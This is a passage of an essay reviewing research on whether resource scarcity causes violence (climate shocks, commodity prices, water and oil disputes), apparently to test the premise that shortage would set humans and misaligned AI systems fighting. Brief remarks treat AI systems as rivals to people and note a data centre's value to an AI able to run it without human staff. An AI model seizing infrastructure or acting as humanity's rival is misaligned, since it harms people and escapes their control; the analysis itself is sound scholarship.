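
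### Drought, El Niño and places already at risk

An average effect might be small because weather matters a great deal in a few places and hardly at all in the rest. The Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Climate and Conflict* (2025) contrasts two views of how climate could contribute to violence. Some researchers think that shortages of water and farmland lead to violence directly. Others call climate change a "threat multiplier" because it worsens existing dangers, for example by damaging the economy.

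Michelini (2025), in *Drought impacts on armed conflict primarily explained by pre-existing conflict risk*, tested the second view on droughts around the world between 1991 and 2015. The study defined drought as a period at least one standard deviation drier than normal for the place and season, allowing for evaporation as well as rain. Earlier researchers had each tested one or two conditions that might make drought more dangerous, such as ethnic divisions or high infant mortality, while Michelini considered 66 at once. To avoid relying on a single choice of method, Michelini repeated the analysis for eight regions, three types of conflict, four sizes of map square and 14 combinations of period and delay. Of the 1,344 possible versions, about 910 covered enough fighting to produce a result.

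Only one condition, how likely conflict was before the drought, mattered across a broad range of versions. It had a statistically significant influence on the number of people killed in drought-related fighting in 17.7 per cent of versions. This is weak evidence, since about 10 per cent would pass the test's significance threshold by chance. The typical effect was also tiny, with each additional percentage point of existing risk raising drought's effect on deaths by about 0.25 per cent. At least a quarter of the estimates went in the opposite direction. Michelini concludes that droughts play only a small part in armed conflict, even after allowing for differences between places.

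A study published in May 2026 gives more support to the idea that drought matters. Tyler Bagwell, a doctoral student in statistics at Rice University, and colleagues examined two natural climate cycles. In one, the tropical Pacific alternates between a warm phase, El Niño, and a cool phase, La Niña. The other, the Indian Ocean Dipole, is a similar cycle in the temperature of the Indian Ocean. Their paper, *Global and Regional Climate Modes Modulate Armed Conflict Risk* (title as given in WashU's *Diana O'Brien Co-Authors a New Article*), covers 1950 to 2023 and, according to Table.Media's *Climate fluctuations* (2026), 555 conflicts. Two undergraduates read news reports in several languages to work out where each conflict began.

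El Niño makes a good natural experiment because it brings drought to some regions and heavy rain to others. According to Rice University's *Climate patterns may shape where violent conflict risks are amplified*, the risk of conflict worldwide was higher during El Niño than during La Niña, but mainly in regions that El Niño makes drier. The team found no credible link in regions that it makes wetter. If El Niño affected conflict through something that reaches every country, such as the world price of grain, the wet regions should have become more violent too. Both phases of the Indian Ocean Dipole raised the risk in places whose weather depends heavily on it, particularly the Horn of Africa and parts of Southeast Asia.

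The result refines an older estimate, reported in Inside Climate News' *Climate Shifts Drove Wars in 90-Plus Nations Since 1950, Study Shows*, that El Niño triggered 21 per cent of conflicts in tropical states between 1950 and 2004. The newer study locates the danger in the drier regions, and its claims are weaker. Frederi Viens, a statistician who co-wrote it, told Rice University that "we can't say definitively that climate causes conflict", only that some climate patterns change its probability.

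Bagwell and colleagues also found that the risk of conflict did not rise steadily with exposure to El Niño. Inside Climate News' *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War* reports that violence became more likely only once drought had passed certain thresholds, although this pattern changed with the size of the areas the team compared. A threshold might help reconcile the study with Michelini's. Most of the droughts in Michelini's data were moderate and many were local, whereas a strong El Niño can dry out a whole region for a season. The studies also measured different outcomes, since Bagwell's team looked at where conflicts began and Michelini's main results concern how many people died in them.

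Some independent evidence supports treating the two separately. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre finds more consistent evidence that climate affects the course of existing conflicts than that it starts new ones, and more for local clashes than for major wars. It has only medium confidence in either conclusion. The second conclusion also fits poorly with the original African result, which appeared for large wars but disappeared when Burke's team added small ones. After more than 15 years, researchers still disagree about which kind of violence the weather affects most.

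### How weather ranks among the causes of war

Regressions can't compare a drought with a weak state as causes of conflict, so Mach and colleagues asked experts to make the comparison. Their panel of 11 included Burke, Buhaug and other political scientists, economists and geographers who had reached conflicting conclusions. Each expert gave an interview of six to eight hours, and the group then met for two days. The transcripts of both ran to 950 pages.

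All the experts agreed that climate had affected armed conflict within countries over the past century. Their best estimates of the share of conflict risk that it had influenced ranged from 3 to 20 per cent, and every expert's own range included 10 per cent. "Risk" here combines the likelihood of conflict with the damage it does, so a drought that prolonged an existing war would count, and the estimates don't mean that climate caused up to a fifth of civil wars. On average, the experts estimated that climate had substantially raised the risk in 5 per cent of conflicts.

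The experts also ranked 16 possible causes of conflict by their influence. The top four were low economic and social development, weak states, inequality between groups, and a recent history of violence. Climate ranked low, and the experts were less certain about its influence than about any other cause's. Climate also had relatively little effect on the four leading causes. It was more likely to affect conflict through economic shocks and dependence on natural resources, but the experts thought these had much less influence on conflict overall.

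*Modelling armed conflict risk under climate change*, a 2022 machine-learning study, produced a similar ranking from data rather than expert opinion. Stable background conditions contributed more than 96 per cent of the model's explanation of where and when conflict occurred, while departures from normal weather contributed a little over 2.5 per cent. Researchers who study weather reasonably object to such comparisons, because background conditions mostly explain where wars occur. Those conditions will therefore account for most of the success of a model that predicts both place and time, even if weather has a large effect on timing. The expert ranking is more useful here because the panel could consider how each cause works as well as how well it predicts conflict.

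Asking experts has its own weaknesses, since all 11 had read the same literature, including its biased samples, and some were judging their own work. Their agreement is still some evidence, because they had spent a decade attacking each other's methods. They agreed much less about future warming. Their individual estimates of the probability that about 4°C of warming would substantially increase conflict risk, if societies otherwise stayed as they are today, ranged from 10 to 50 per cent.

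The panel had low confidence in all the mechanisms that might connect climate to violence. One reason is that scarcity can have opposite effects. Mach and colleagues note that it can increase the risk of conflict, but can also lead people to cooperate so that everyone gets a fair share. It may also reduce violence because people spend more time finding food, or because an armed group can no longer feed itself. A regression averages these cases, so a β near zero could mean that scarcity has little effect, or that it causes fights in some places and prevents them in others.

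### Is a weather effect a scarcity effect?

The usual explanation for the link between heat and war is that heat reduces harvests. Crops lose more water and mature too fast. Bollfrass and Shaver cite estimates that yields of African staple crops often fall by 10 to 30 per cent for each degree of warming. Farmers then have less food and income, which may make fighting more attractive to them.

To test this explanation, Bollfrass and Shaver used satellite maps to divide the world's provinces into those with cropland and those with almost none. They then compared temperature with conflicts that killed at least 25 people between 1989 and 2008. Hotter provinces had more conflict in both groups, and local crop failure cannot explain the link where there are almost no crops. The researchers also left out provinces with camps for refugees or displaced people, to reduce the chance that migrants from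 failing farms had brought the violence.

The study's design is weaker than that of the best weather studies because it compares hot provinces with cooler ones in the same country and year, rather than comparing each province with itself over time. The researchers acknowledge that hot provinces may differ from cool ones in lasting ways they could not measure. A distant drought could still affect a province without farms by raising food prices there. The study makes it harder to assume that heat causes conflict only through local crops, but it doesn't rule out scarcity as a cause.

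Heat may also affect people directly. *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk*, a 2024 review by Xie and colleagues, describes two psychological and social explanations, neither of which requires a shortage of resources. One is that uncomfortable heat makes people irritable and more likely to react aggressively. The other is that hot weather changes people's routines and brings more of them into contact, which creates more opportunities for violence.

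Suicide is a useful comparison because it involves no rival to defeat and nothing to seize. All the suicide studies in *Association of Rising Ambient Temperatures with Increased Violence Worldwide*, a 2025 review, found that suicide rose with temperature. Seven of them covered a total of 468,905 deaths. Some of these people may have lost crops or income, but scarcity is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. If heat can increase violence without a shortage, at least part of the effect in the meta-analyses could be unrelated to resources.

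Rainfall should be a better test of scarcity than temperature, because too little rain reduces water and food without necessarily making people hot. The meta-analyses found larger effects for temperature than for rain. This is some evidence against the scarcity explanation, but it is not decisive, because heat also damages crops. In Africa between 1981 and 2002, Burke's team found that conflict of all sizes was slightly more common in wetter years. *Identifying the impact of rainfall variability on conflicts at the monthly level* reports that a lack of rain did not make conflict more likely, but heavy rain made it less likely, perhaps because flooded roads and poor visibility make fighting difficult. So even when dry months are more violent than wet ones, the reason may be that armies can move more easily, rather than scarcity.

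The El Niño study is the best evidence for the scarcity theory. It found that conflict rose in the drier regions and not in the wetter ones, as the theory predicts. Justin Mankin, a climate scientist who co-wrote the study, told Inside Climate News that long dry periods can damage livelihoods and make it easier for armed groups to find recruits in unstable regions. But he also said that social, political and economic factors influenced conflict far more than climate did. Regions that El Niño dries out are often hotter as well, so the study doesn't completely separate the effects of thirst and hunger from those of heat.

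For the argument about AI, these distinctions matter more than the size of β. If violence rises because heat makes people irritable, we can't infer anything about how an AI system would behave when electricity runs short. If it rises because hungry farmers join rebel armies, we may learn something about people who lose resources to AI, though the evidence, like Homer-Dixon's, comes mainly from poor countries with weak governments. Only violence over the scarce resource itself would directly support the premise that a shortage makes rivals fight, and weather regressions cannot isolate such violence.

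A shortage can also remove the reason to fight. *Climate, Crops, and Postharvest Conflict* (2023) examines violence in African farming areas in the months after the harvest, when farmers have grain in store. El Niño tends to reduce harvests in the region. The paper finds that in areas with average exposure, a moderately strong El Niño reduced violence against civilians by just over 3 per cent and fighting between armed groups by just under 3 per cent in the early postharvest season. This is probably because armed men had less reason to attack farmers with little to steal, and commanders could not easily feed an army on the march.

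## When valuable resources bring violence

If armed men leave farmers alone after a bad harvest, violence may be tied more closely to wealth than to need. Many civil war researchers start from this idea. *This mine is mine!* (Berman, Couttenier and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Jebel Amer, a gold mine in Sudan's Darfur region. Two Arab tribes, the Rizeigat and the Bani Hussein, began fighting for control of it in January 2013, killing more than 800 people and driving about 150,000 from their homes. Nobody needs gold to stay alive, but the mine was a contestable prize, meaning wealth that a group can seize and hold by force.

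The resource curse is economists' name for the tendency of resource-rich countries to suffer slow growth, bad government and civil war. Blaming civil war on abundance seems to contradict Homer-Dixon, who blamed shortage.

### The decision to join a rebellion

Suppose a farm labourer is deciding whether to join a rebel army. In the simplest economic model, he joins if

p × V − c > w

Here p is the chance that the rebellion succeeds, V is his share of the prize, c is what the danger and hardship of fighting cost him, and w is the income he gives up to fight, which economists call the opportunity cost. The following dollar figures are invented, and p is always 10 per cent.

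| Situation | p × V | c | Gain from fighting | w | Does he join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 1,800 | 300 | 1,500 | 1,800 | No |
| Poor harvest | 1,800 | 300 | 1,500 | 1,200 | Yes |
| Higher oil price | 2,400 | 300 | 2,100 | 1,800 | Yes |
| Poor harvest, and the rebels live off crops | 1,200 | 300 | 900 | 1,200 | No |

After the poor harvest, he decides to fight because his income has fallen by a third. When the oil price rises, his income stays the same, but he decides to fight because his share of the prize grows from 18,000 to 24,000 dollars. In the last row, the harvest cuts both his income and the prize by a third, and he stays at home. That would fit the fall in violence after El Niño damaged African harvests.

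Few people calculate how much income they would lose by fighting before they join an armed group, but some behave as if they had. Collier and Hoeffler (2004), in *Greed and grievance in civil war*, acknowledge that non-economists find this idea fanciful and offer the Russian civil war as an example. The Red and White armies had four million desertions between them, and the desertion rate was ten times higher in summer than in winter. Most of the soldiers were peasants, who lost more income by being away at harvest time.

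The model covers only the recruit's choice. It doesn't explain why the rebels' leaders and the government fail to divide the prize peacefully, which is the question the bargaining model of war addresses.

### Resource dependence and weak states

Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, economists at Oxford, ran the best-known test of the role of opportunity in civil war. They studied 161 countries between 1960 and 1999, during which 79 civil wars took place, and asked how the five-year periods in which a war began differed from the rest. They compared measures of grievance, such as inequality, repression and ethnic division, with measures of the opportunity to rebel, such as low incomes and natural resources that rebels could extort money from. The opportunity measures predicted war much better.

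Their most famous result concerns primary commodities, which are raw or barely processed goods such as oil, timber and coffee. The risk of war rose with the share of these exports in national income, but only up to a point. Their later work put that point at about a quarter. Beyond it, a government may be so rich that rebellion is hopeless, as in Saudi Arabia. In the model's terms, oil raises V but can also lower p.

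The simple averages barely show this. Commodity exports came to 14.9 per cent of national income before the periods in which a new war began and 16.9 per cent before the peaceful ones. The two groups differed in their spread, since the peaceful countries tended to depend on commodities either very little or very heavily.

But a weak state could cause both dependence on raw-material exports and war. *Can climate change-induced resource scarcity increase the likelihood of conflict?*, an article from the International Growth Centre, points out that a country where the rule of law is weak may struggle to attract manufacturers. An oil company, however, has to go where the oil is. A badly governed country may therefore export little except raw materials, and its government may also be too weak to deter rebels. Raw-material exports and war would then be correlated even if nobody had fought over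 the resources. Collier and Hoeffler accept that rebels might be responding to corruption and poor public services. Another weakness is that their measure, the commodity share, also rises when the rest of the economy shrinks, as it may when investors expect a war.

*Greed and grievance* also drew criticism for its conclusions about motives. *The Frightful Inadequacy of Most of the Statistics* objects that Collier and Hoeffler try to determine rebels' motives "without studying rebels and rebellions". The objection is fair, though Collier and Hoeffler concede that they cannot observe motives and that greedy rebels and mistaken idealists would look the same in their data.

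In *Primary Commodity Exports and Civil War*, the political scientist James Fearon found that the link between commodity exports and war did not hold up under small changes to the sample, even with Collier and Hoeffler's own data. The remaining effect came mainly from oil. Fearon thought this was probably because oil producers have weak governments for their level of income and because control of the state or of an oil region is a tempting prize, rather than because oil gives rebels start-up money. So weak government may be part of how oil leads to war, as well as a rival explanation, and comparisons between countries can't separate the two.

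### Coffee and oil in Colombia

World prices, like weather, offer a way around the problem. A Colombian village cannot change the price of oil, and its local government doesn't become weaker just when the price rises. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict*, Dube and Vargas (2013) used world prices to study Colombia's civil war, in which left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government fought one another. Their data covered more than 21,000 violent events between 1988 and 2005, taken from newspapers and from Catholic priests in remote areas.

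Dube and Vargas compared 978 Colombian municipalities to see whether, when the coffee price changed, violence changed more in places that grew a lot of coffee than in places that grew none. They did the same for oil. Colombia sold less than 1 per cent of the world's oil exports, so its war could hardly affect the oil price. But it was the second-largest coffee exporter for most of the period, and fighting there might have pushed the coffee price up. Dube and Vargas therefore used only the coffee price movements that they could trace to exports from Brazil, Vietnam and Indonesia.

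Between 1997 and 2003 the price paid to Colombian coffee growers roughly halved. (Dube and Vargas report a fall of 68 per cent, but that figure is a difference in logarithms.) Compared with places without coffee, the average coffee municipality had 18 per cent more guerrilla attacks, 31 per cent more paramilitary attacks, 22 per cent more clashes and 14 per cent more casualties. Dube and Vargas estimate that the slump led to about 1,000 additional deaths.

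Oil had the opposite effect. Its price nearly quadrupled between 1998 and 2005, and paramilitary attacks rose by 14 per cent in the average oil municipality relative to places without oil. Guerrilla attacks, clashes and casualties showed no clear change, so the oil result is narrower than the coffee one. It also comes from only 39 oil municipalities.

Evidence on wages and public money helps to explain the difference. For each 1 per cent fall in the coffee price, wages in the average coffee municipality fell by 0.56 per cent and working hours by 0.43 per cent, relative to other places. People therefore gave up less income by joining an armed group, and the paramilitaries reportedly paid more than the legal minimum wage. The oil price had no clear effect on wages or hours, but when it rose, local governments received more in oil royalties, and paramilitaries kidnapped more politicians and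 community leaders in the oil areas. In an earlier draft, Dube and Vargas describe how six mayors gave one paramilitary group control of more than half of their towns' budgets. Paramilitaries also drilled many holes in the main oil pipeline to steal oil.

Dube and Vargas tested other explanations. Farmers might have switched from coffee to coca, the raw material of cocaine, and brought in the drug war, but satellite images showed no such switch in the coffee areas. The paramilitaries might have come to the oil towns as hired guards, but massacres of civilians rose there too, which guard work would not easily explain. The pattern also held for other exports. Violence fell when the prices of sugar, bananas, palm oil and tobacco rose, and increased with the prices of coal and gold.

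### Why the type of good matters

Growing coffee in Colombia is labour-intensive, so wages make up a large part of the cost. Workers pick the beans by hand on steep slopes, and farmers hire them for up to five months a year. Oil production is capital-intensive. It needs expensive equipment but few workers, so most of the income goes to the owners and the state.

The draft by Dube and Vargas sets out the consequences in a model by the economists Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó. Of L people, Lₛ live by armed theft and together take a share S of everything the economy produces. The others earn a wage w, and the owners of capital K earn a return r. People move between work and theft until both pay equally well:

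(S / Lₛ) × [rK + w(L − Lₛ)] = (1 − S) × w

The left side is one thief's cut of the national income, and the right side is a worker's wage after the thieves have taken their share. Dividing both sides by w gives

(S / Lₛ) × [(r / w)K + L − Lₛ] = 1 − S

The wage, w, and the return on capital, r, now appear only as the ratio r / w. If r rises relative to w, theft pays better than work, so more people steal. A boom that raised both by the same proportion would leave the number of thieves unchanged, although there would be more to steal. A higher coffee price raises wages relative to the return on capital, and a higher oil price does the opposite.

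Two results from other researchers support this explanation. Higher banana prices made conflict worse where large plantations grew the fruit, but not where small farms employed many workers. In Afghanistan, where growing wheat takes relatively little labour, higher wheat prices did not reduce conflict as higher farm prices generally did elsewhere. If the difference between coffee and oil came from something peculiar to farming, higher prices for these crops should have had the same effect as higher coffee prices.

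### African mines

Colombia might be unusual, since its war had been going on since the 1960s. Berman and colleagues divided all of Africa into squares about 55 kilometres across and examined violence in each between 1997 and 2010. They had the locations of large mines and the world prices of the minerals those mines produced. Their regression has fixed effects for each square and for each country in each year, so a national government's collapse cannot explain the results. In case fighting was causing mines to close, they also repeated the analysis using only places where mines had stayed open or stayed shut throughout.

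In mining areas, the chance of at least one violent event in a year rose from 16.9 to 22.5 per cent when mineral prices rose by one standard deviation. Prices climbed steeply over the period, mainly because of demand from countries such as China and India. Berman and colleagues estimate that this climb accounted for 14 to 24 per cent of average violence across African countries. These figures include riots and protests as well as armed conflict, with no minimum number of deaths, but the price rises also increased battles.

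Mines also affected violence elsewhere. After a rebel group captured a mining area, its later fighting roughly tripled. A prize that pays for weapons and recruits changes more than V, because it also makes the next attack more likely to succeed. Capturing a mine doesn't necessarily end the fighting, since the winner can then afford to fight for other things, and a local dispute can grow into a regional war.

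### Forty-six natural experiments

By 2020 hundreds of researchers had studied commodity prices and conflict, with contradictory results. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2021) combined the best of this work in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?* They narrowed 3,346 search results to 46 studies that used world prices as something close to an experiment, and could put the results of 37 of them on a common scale.

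The table gives their estimates of how much conflict rises, in standard deviations, when a price rises by one standard deviation. The first set uses the usual weighted average of a meta-analysis. The second also allows the true effect to differ from place to place, so it is a better guide to places nobody has studied.

| Commodity | Number of estimates | Weighted average | Allowing the effect to differ |
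|---|---|---|---|
| Farm goods | 45 | −0.021 | −0.009 (not significant) |
| Oil and gas | 13 | +0.010 | +0.010 |
| Minerals dug by hand | 16 | +0.004 | +0.004 (borderline) |
| Minerals from commercial mines | 4 | 0.000 (not significant) | +0.003 (not significant) |
| All types together | 88 | −0.001 (not significant) | +0.004 (not significant) |

Higher prices have no average effect on conflict when all commodities are pooled, because the effects of coffee and oil cancel out. A researcher who looked only at the pooled result could easily conclude that resources don't matter. The estimated effects look tiny, but price changes can be large. Blair and colleagues calculate that coffee prices in Peru and Colombia rose by 190 per cent between 1993 and 1998, and that their estimate for farm commodities would imply a 55 per cent fall in attacks in the coffee areas.

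The oil result is the firmest, since both methods give the same answer. The farm result is weaker than it looks, because it loses statistical significance when the analysis allows the effect to vary. Blair and colleagues attribute the result for hand-dug minerals to how easy they are to loot. Unskilled workers can find diamonds in a riverbed, a rebel can carry them in a pocket, and no army can guard a whole river. Rebels gain little from seizing a commercial mine if they have no engineers and no way to ship tonnes of ore.

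That last point seems to conflict with the African study, whose data come mainly from large mines. Four estimates are too few to settle the question, and the two findings may be compatible. Large mines often have small diggings around them, so Berman and colleagues treat a square with a large mine as an area where people probably also dig by hand.

Oil provides a clearer test of whether a resource has to be easy to seize to cause violence. A study of 132 countries by Andersen and colleagues found that higher oil prices worsened conflict in countries with onshore oil and reduced it in those with offshore oil. Governments collect money from both, but rebels can attack a forest pipeline much more easily than a platform at sea.

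Most of these studies measure how much fighting there is, not whether a new war begins. The best-known study of whether commodity prices affect the start of civil wars, by Samuel Bazzi and Christopher Blattman in 2014, found no effect. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, argues that this was because their price index was flawed. The index weighted each commodity by its share of a country's recent exports, which changes over time. Suppose coffee costs 4 dollars a kilo and cotton 2. If unrest shuts coffee farms and coffee's share of exports drops, the index falls even though neither price has changed. The index then partly measures the unrest that comes before a war.

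Ciccone used the same data on 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007 but kept the shares fixed. With fixed shares, a one-standard-deviation rise in farm prices cut the risk of a new civil war by about 30 per cent, for example from 2 per cent a year to about 1.4 per cent. Fixed shares are the standard method, and there is a good reason to use them here, although results that depend on how a researcher builds an index deserve some suspicion. The evidence that falling farm incomes help to start civil wars is now stronger than it was when Blair and colleagues wrote.

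### Scarce in the world, plentiful in one place

Mildner and colleagues divide research on resources and civil violence into studies that blame scarcity and studies that blame abundance. The two groups are often describing the same resource on different scales. Gold is expensive because it is scarce worldwide, and Jebel Amer was worth fighting over because it had a lot of gold in one place. A resource that is scarce globally but plentiful locally is an attractive target, provided that someone can take it by force.

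In *Securing the environment and securing states*, Luterbacher and Norrlöf (2008) attribute the apparent paradox to scholars' neglect of institutions, the rules that determine who may use a resource. Institutions are also part of the answer, because secure ownership makes a resource harder to contest. But the difference in scale would remain even if every country had the same laws.

"Scarcity causes conflict" is a poor summary because the effect of a shortage depends on the resource. In 1994 frost destroyed much of Brazil's coffee crop, and the world price jumped. Dube and Vargas estimate that this shortage made Colombia's coffee areas more peaceful than they would otherwise have been, because it raised coffee pickers' wages. Brazil and Vietnam then planted more, coffee became abundant, and violence in Colombia's coffee areas increased. A world shortage of oil has the opposite effect in Colombia's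 oil towns, where it increases violence.

Violence within countries becomes more likely when the wealth a group could seize grows relative to what its members can earn in peace. Shortage can cause this shift by ruining farmers or by raising the value of a mine, but it can also prevent violence by leaving nothing to seize.

This changes what the third premise of the argument about AI would have to claim. A shortage of electricity would make power stations and data centres more valuable, but that alone would not make violence likely. The likelihood would also depend on whether an attacker could capture them in working order, and on how much each side would lose by giving up trade with the other. A data centre is more like a commercial mine than a riverbed full of diamonds, because it is of little use without skilled staff, spare parts and a steady supply of power. It would be worth much more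 to an AI system that could do without human staff than to any rebel army.

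## Water and oil between states

The fighting in Colombia and around African mines took place inside countries. States should be better at seizing resources than rebels, since they have armies and engineers and no police force above them. Salib and Goldstein compare people and misaligned AI systems to rival states. If shortage pushes capable rivals into war, it should show in how states treat shared rivers and their neighbours' oil fields.

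### What governments do about shared rivers

In 1995 Ismail Serageldin, a vice-president of the World Bank, predicted that the wars of the next century would be about fresh water. The geographer Aaron Wolf set up the Transboundary Freshwater Dispute Database, which researchers can use to check such warnings against history. *Conflict and Cooperation over International Freshwater Resources*, by Yoffe, Wolf and Giordano, collected reports of countries quarrelling or cooperating over the water of international rivers between 1948 and 1999. It scored each event from −7, a formal declaration of war over water, to +7, the voluntary union of two nations.

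| Type of event | Score | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Freshwater treaty | +6 | 157 |
| Other agreement or practical support | +3 to +5 | 443 |
| Friendly words | +1 to +2 | 628 |
| Neutral | 0 | 96 |
| Hostile words | −1 to −2 | 414 |
| Hostile diplomatic, economic or political acts | −3 to −4 | 56 |
| Small military acts | −5 | 16 |
| Extensive war acts | −6 | 21 |
| Declaration of war | −7 | 0 |

Of the 1,831 events, 67 per cent were cooperative and 28 per cent hostile. More than half were only verbal, and without these the imbalance is larger, with 600 cooperative acts against 93 hostile ones. Military acts make up about 2 per cent of all the events. *Reflections on transboundary water conflict and cooperation trends*, a later review by Turgul, McCracken, Wolf and colleagues (2024), still finds no modern case of states going to war over water.

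The scores understate some violence. In June 1999 herdsmen in a Malian village refused to let a Mauritanian horseman use their watering hole. He came back with his clansmen, and 13 people died in the attack and the reprisals. The event scored −3, the same as cancelling a water agreement, presumably because the two governments had not fought each other.

Scarcity was a poor predictor of conflict over rivers. Yoffe and colleagues found no significant link between the water available per person in a river basin and hostility over that water, and dry regions were about as cooperative as most others. In the 11 basins with yearly rainfall data, countries cooperated slightly more in very dry years than in wet ones. Countries that were unfriendly in general also tended to be unfriendly over water, but even this explained only about 12 per cent of the variation.

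The worst events were nevertheless about scarcity in one sense, since 19 of the 21 extensive war acts concerned the quantity of water. The other two concerned infrastructure such as dams. Shortage may therefore be the issue in the rare cases when hostile neighbours fight over a river, but not the cause of their hostility.

### Why water is hard to fight for

An upstream country can usually take more water without using force. Its downstream neighbour has a stronger motive for war, but bombing a dam doesn't secure the river permanently. To do that, it would have to occupy and hold the headwaters, which is realistic only if it is much stronger than the upstream country. This may be one reason Turgul and colleagues report only a weak association between conflict and countries' upstream or downstream positions.

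Substitutes are also often cheaper than war. If desalinated seawater costs 50 cents a cubic metre, a coastal country that loses a billion cubic metres a year can replace it for 500 million dollars a year, far less than the cost of most wars. Desalination works for cities but not for most farms, which use much more water and can't pay as much for it. A dry country can instead save farm water by importing food, since growing a tonne of wheat takes something like 1,000 tonnes of water. Poor countries may be unable to afford either desalination or imported food.

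Governments have also signed more than 650 freshwater agreements since 1948. Yoffe and colleagues found that in basins with many dams, relations averaged +4.2 with a treaty and +2.5 without one. Relations in the three years before signing were, if anything, slightly worse than usual, which suggests that the gap isn't just due to friendly countries signing more treaties.

A treaty can still be a bad deal for the weaker side. Turgul and colleagues describe research on "hydro-hegemony", in which a dominant country, such as Israel on the Jordan or India on the Ganges, maintains arrangements that look cooperative but are very unequal. Event counts correctly record these arrangements as peaceful, but they don't measure whether the weaker country got enough water. Turgul and colleagues also report a slight rise in conflict since 2000 and a drop in new agreements, from more than 120 in the 1990s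 to just over 40 in the 2010s.

### More violence over water inside countries

Local violence over water appears to be rising much faster. The *Water Conflict Chronology fact sheet* (2025) from the Pacific Institute, an American think tank, reports 420 violent events in 2024, nearly 20 per cent more than in 2023. The institute lists 24 for 2000.

The chronology includes events in which water was a trigger, a weapon or a casualty of violence, so its 420 events for 2024 were not all fights over scarce water. Attacks on water infrastructure, such as an army shelling a pumping station, made up 61 per cent, disputes over access or control 34 per cent (roughly 143 events), and uses of water as a weapon 5 per cent. Wolf's team left out disputes within a single country and attacks on waterworks in wars fought over other issues, so the two sources can both be right.

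Some of the increase must also come from better reporting. In *Definitions, Methods, & Sources*, the Pacific Institute says that its chronology draws on news reports and databases of violence, and lists several major revisions since 2018. Yoffe and colleagues warned that their counts rose over time partly because electronic news archives made recent events easier to find. But better reporting probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because online news was already widespread by 2020, and Al Jazeera's *Where water conflicts pose the biggest threat in 2026* (2026) reports a nearly fourfold increase since then.

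Even 143 local disputes in a year are a serious problem. They fit the evidence from earlier sections that shortage does more harm where people are poor and the state is weak, but they are not evidence that shortage drives well-armed governments to war.

### The Indus and the Nile

India and Pakistan have come closer than most countries to a war involving water. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 gave India the three eastern rivers of the Indus system and gave Pakistan most of the water in the three larger western ones. It stayed in force through wars in 1965, 1971 and 1999. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and suspended the treaty the next day. Pakistan's government said it would treat any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war. In May the two countries fought for four days with aircraft,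 missiles and drones. The ceasefire didn't restore the treaty, and in early 2026 India was still refusing to return to it.

The killings and the older dispute over Kashmir drove this crisis. Water played some part, as India had been asking since 2023 to renegotiate the treaty, citing its growing population and need for clean energy. But no sudden shortage preceded the fighting, and India lacked the reservoirs to hold back much of the western rivers' summer flow. Hostility between the two countries led India to suspend a working water treaty to put pressure on Pakistan. If India builds enough storage to withhold more of that flow, the suspension could itself become a cause of war.

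Shortage matters much more in the dispute over the Nile. Egypt gets more than 90 per cent of its fresh water from the river. Over half of the Nile's water comes from the Blue Nile, where Ethiopia began building the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam in 2011. Ethiopia started filling the reservoir in 2020 and opened the completed dam in September 2025, without a binding agreement with Egypt or Sudan. In January 2026, Donald Trump offered to restart American mediation.

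The dam produces electricity, so most of the water it holds eventually flows on to Egypt. Egypt and Ethiopia mainly disagree about how much water Ethiopia must release in a long drought, and who gets to decide. Egypt cites a 1959 agreement that divided the river between Egypt and Sudan, but Ethiopia had no part in it and doesn't accept it. Egyptian politicians have talked of force more than once, but Egypt has not attacked. It has no border with Ethiopia, and destroying a full reservoir would flood Sudan. Good rains also meant that filling the reservoir hurt Egypt less than many Egyptians had feared. The hardest test would be several dry years in a row, which hasn't happened yet.

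### The case against oil wars

Meierding (2020) argues in *The Exaggerated Threat of Oil Wars* that states almost never fight major wars to get oil, even though oil seems more likely than water to cause wars. Oil is worth far more per barrel than water, tankers can carry it to any buyer, and armies need it for fuel.

The political scientist Emily Meierding examined 180 clashes between 1912 and 2010 in which countries fought over territory that contained oil or gas, or that they believed did. The clashes ranged from brief border violations to the world wars. She found no classic oil wars, which she defines as severe conflicts in which countries fight to obtain oil. About 20 of the clashes were "oil spats", minor and mostly non-lethal confrontations over oil, none of which grew into a larger war. A separate category, "oil campaigns", covers attacks on oil regions, such as Germany's advance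 into the Caucasus in 1941–42, during wars that had started for other reasons. She classifies only Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 as an "oil gambit".

Meierding argues that oil wars are rare because seizing oil is expensive and risky. The attacker has to pay for an invasion, which may wreck the wells and pipelines it wants. It must then govern a hostile population, and other countries may respond with sanctions or armies. Even if it holds the territory, the foreign companies whose money and skills it needs may stay away. Buying oil avoids these problems. In *Petro-Myths and Petro-Realities*, the conclusion of her book *The Oil Wars Myth*, she adds that states avoided classic oil wars both when a barrel cost less than $10 and when it cost more than $145.

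Her count depends heavily on how she classifies motives. Leaders rarely go to war for a single reason, so a similar test might show few classic wars over religion or trade. She also counts oil campaigns separately from oil wars, which excludes some of the largest attacks on oil regions in history. The evidence supports the claim that a desire for oil seldom makes peaceful states start major wars, but oil may still affect whom they attack once they are fighting.

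### Oil near borders

*The geography of interstate resource wars* (Caselli, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) uses the location of oil to study whether states fight over it. Armies find it harder to reach and hold an oil field deep inside another country than one just across the border. If states fight for oil, neighbours should therefore fight more when the oil is near the border. Having oil could also affect conflict in other ways, for example by paying for weapons, but oil revenue buys the same weapons wherever the oil is.

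In their model, a war redraws the border at random, so oil is more likely to change hands if it lies near the old border. Having oil there makes the country without oil keener to fight and the country with oil more reluctant. These effects don't cancel out, because war is usually so costly that neither side wants it. The country with oil was already unlikely to attack, so its added reluctance prevents few wars, but the temptation for its neighbour can start some.

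The 2013 version of *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars* tests this on 606 pairs of neighbouring countries from 1946 to 2008. When only one country had oil and it lay very near the border, conflict was three to four times as likely as when neither had any. Oil very far from the border made no significant difference. When both countries had oil, conflict was more likely when one country's oil was much closer to the border than the other's.

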